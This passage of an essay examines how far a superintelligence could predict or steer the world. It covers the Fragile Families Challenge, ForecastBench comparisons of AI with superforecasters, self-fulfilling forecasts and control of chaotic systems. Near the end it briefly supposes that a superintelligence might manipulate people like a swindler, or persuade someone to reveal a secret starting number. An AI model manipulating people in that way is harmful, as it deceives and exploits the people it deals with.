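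Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing aging, is possible. Limits on computation often apply only to the hardest cases of a problem, and approximate answers may be good enough. Engineers routinely solve 3-SAT problems with many thousands of variables because practical problems tend to be much easier than the worst ones. A secure generator is unusual because its designers made typical cases hard too, as far as they could.

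### Predicting people's lives

Predicting people may run into all of these limits at once. Heninger and Johnson point out that individual neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances, but nobody knows how much this affects a whole brain or a person's choices.

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth, with nearly 13,000 variables for each family. Using data up to age 9, 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, using

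$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

A perfect prediction has an $R^2$ of 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an $R^2$ of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

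This result does not prove that lives are unpredictable, though it is often taken as proof. The variables may have left out what mattered, such as a supportive teacher or a car accident at age 12. The teams also had far more variables than families, so they had too little data to learn a pattern made of many weak cues. Better methods might do somewhat better on the same data, but no method can infer from that data an accident that happened three years after the last interview.

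### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments cover public events, such as elections and economic figures. ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. It uses Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025, its organizers reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster who was always 91% confident and right 91% of the time would score about 0.081, while 0.101 corresponds to about 89%. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters also clearly beat the best bots in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

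These scores are more than a year old, and the models tested were much weaker than today's. ForecastBench's organizers projected from the trend that AI would match humans in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching humans wouldn't show how close either is to the lowest possible error. If both stopped improving at similar scores, they might have reached that limit, or they might be missing the same information.

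### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of people's behavior can change what it predicts. Suppose that 80% of drivers will take a bridge if nobody publishes a forecast, but that if an app announces $x$%, some drivers avoid the expected traffic and the actual share is $80 - 0.6x$. Announcing 80% would be badly wrong, because only 32% would then take the bridge. Announcing 50% would be correct, because $80 - 0.6 \times 50 = 50$.

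A forecaster who understands how people react can therefore still be right. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that if the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always a forecast that stays correct after publication. If the reaction jumps, there may be no such forecast. For example, if a rival reads a yes-or-no prediction of his next move and always does the opposite, every published prediction is wrong, however intelligent the predictor. A prediction kept secret from him could still be right.

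Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if it were published. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and it fails. If she announces that it is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. Knowing more about the bank doesn't help her choose between the two forecasts. Her choice partly decides what will happen, and accuracy alone gives her no reason to choose the better outcome.

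### Steering instead of predicting

The main objection to all these limits is that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict everything. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader replied that people deal with the weather partly by finding ways to cope with whatever happens. Likewise, an expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after many bounces, so she keeps it where she can control it.

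This works even in a chaotic system. Suppose the distance between an object and its target doubles every second, as roughly happens when someone tries to balance a broomstick. If the object starts one millimeter off and nobody intervenes, it is more than a meter off after ten seconds. Now suppose a controller measures the distance every second, to within one millimeter, and pushes the object back by the amount measured. At most one millimeter of error remains after each push, so the distance never exceeds two millimeters. The controller can therefore predict where the object will be in an hour, which nobody could do if the object were left alone.

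Another reader went further and claimed that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, because tiny pushes can have large effects. That is true in principle for an agent that knows the system well enough to choose the right pushes. But other readers pointed out that the agent has to keep measuring and pushing, and that someone else may be pushing back. An opponent could also base decisions on random numbers that the agent can't predict. Choosing the pushes that would move a hurricane a month from now would require much of the same hard-to-get knowledge as forecasting the weather a month ahead.

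People may be easier to manipulate than to predict. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone, since it couldn't foresee every reaction. A reader replied that ordinary people manipulate each other all the time. The reply seems right, because a swindler can succeed without knowing what a victim will say next, as long as most of the possible conversations end with the victim handing over money.

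Steering therefore supports much of the idea that a superintelligence would be powerful, but much less of the claim that it would predict what humans can't. Steering makes some events predictable by changing them, but it doesn't help with anything the system can't influence, such as the decay of an atom or next month's weather. A superintelligence could get around a secure generator only by changing the problem, for example by persuading someone to reveal the starting number. A system that people use only for advice could still recommend plans that work in many different futures, and if it did this very well, it would be valuable even if its forecasts were only slightly better than ours.

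A machine could be much more capable than people within these limits. As one LessWrong reader pointed out, a machine that did the work of trillions of very clever people at 100 times human speed wouldn't be omniscient, but it would far surpass us. How much better it would be at prediction depends on how far people are from the lowest possible error in each field. People can already predict a biased coin as well as possible, but they were far from the lowest possible error with the retinal photographs.
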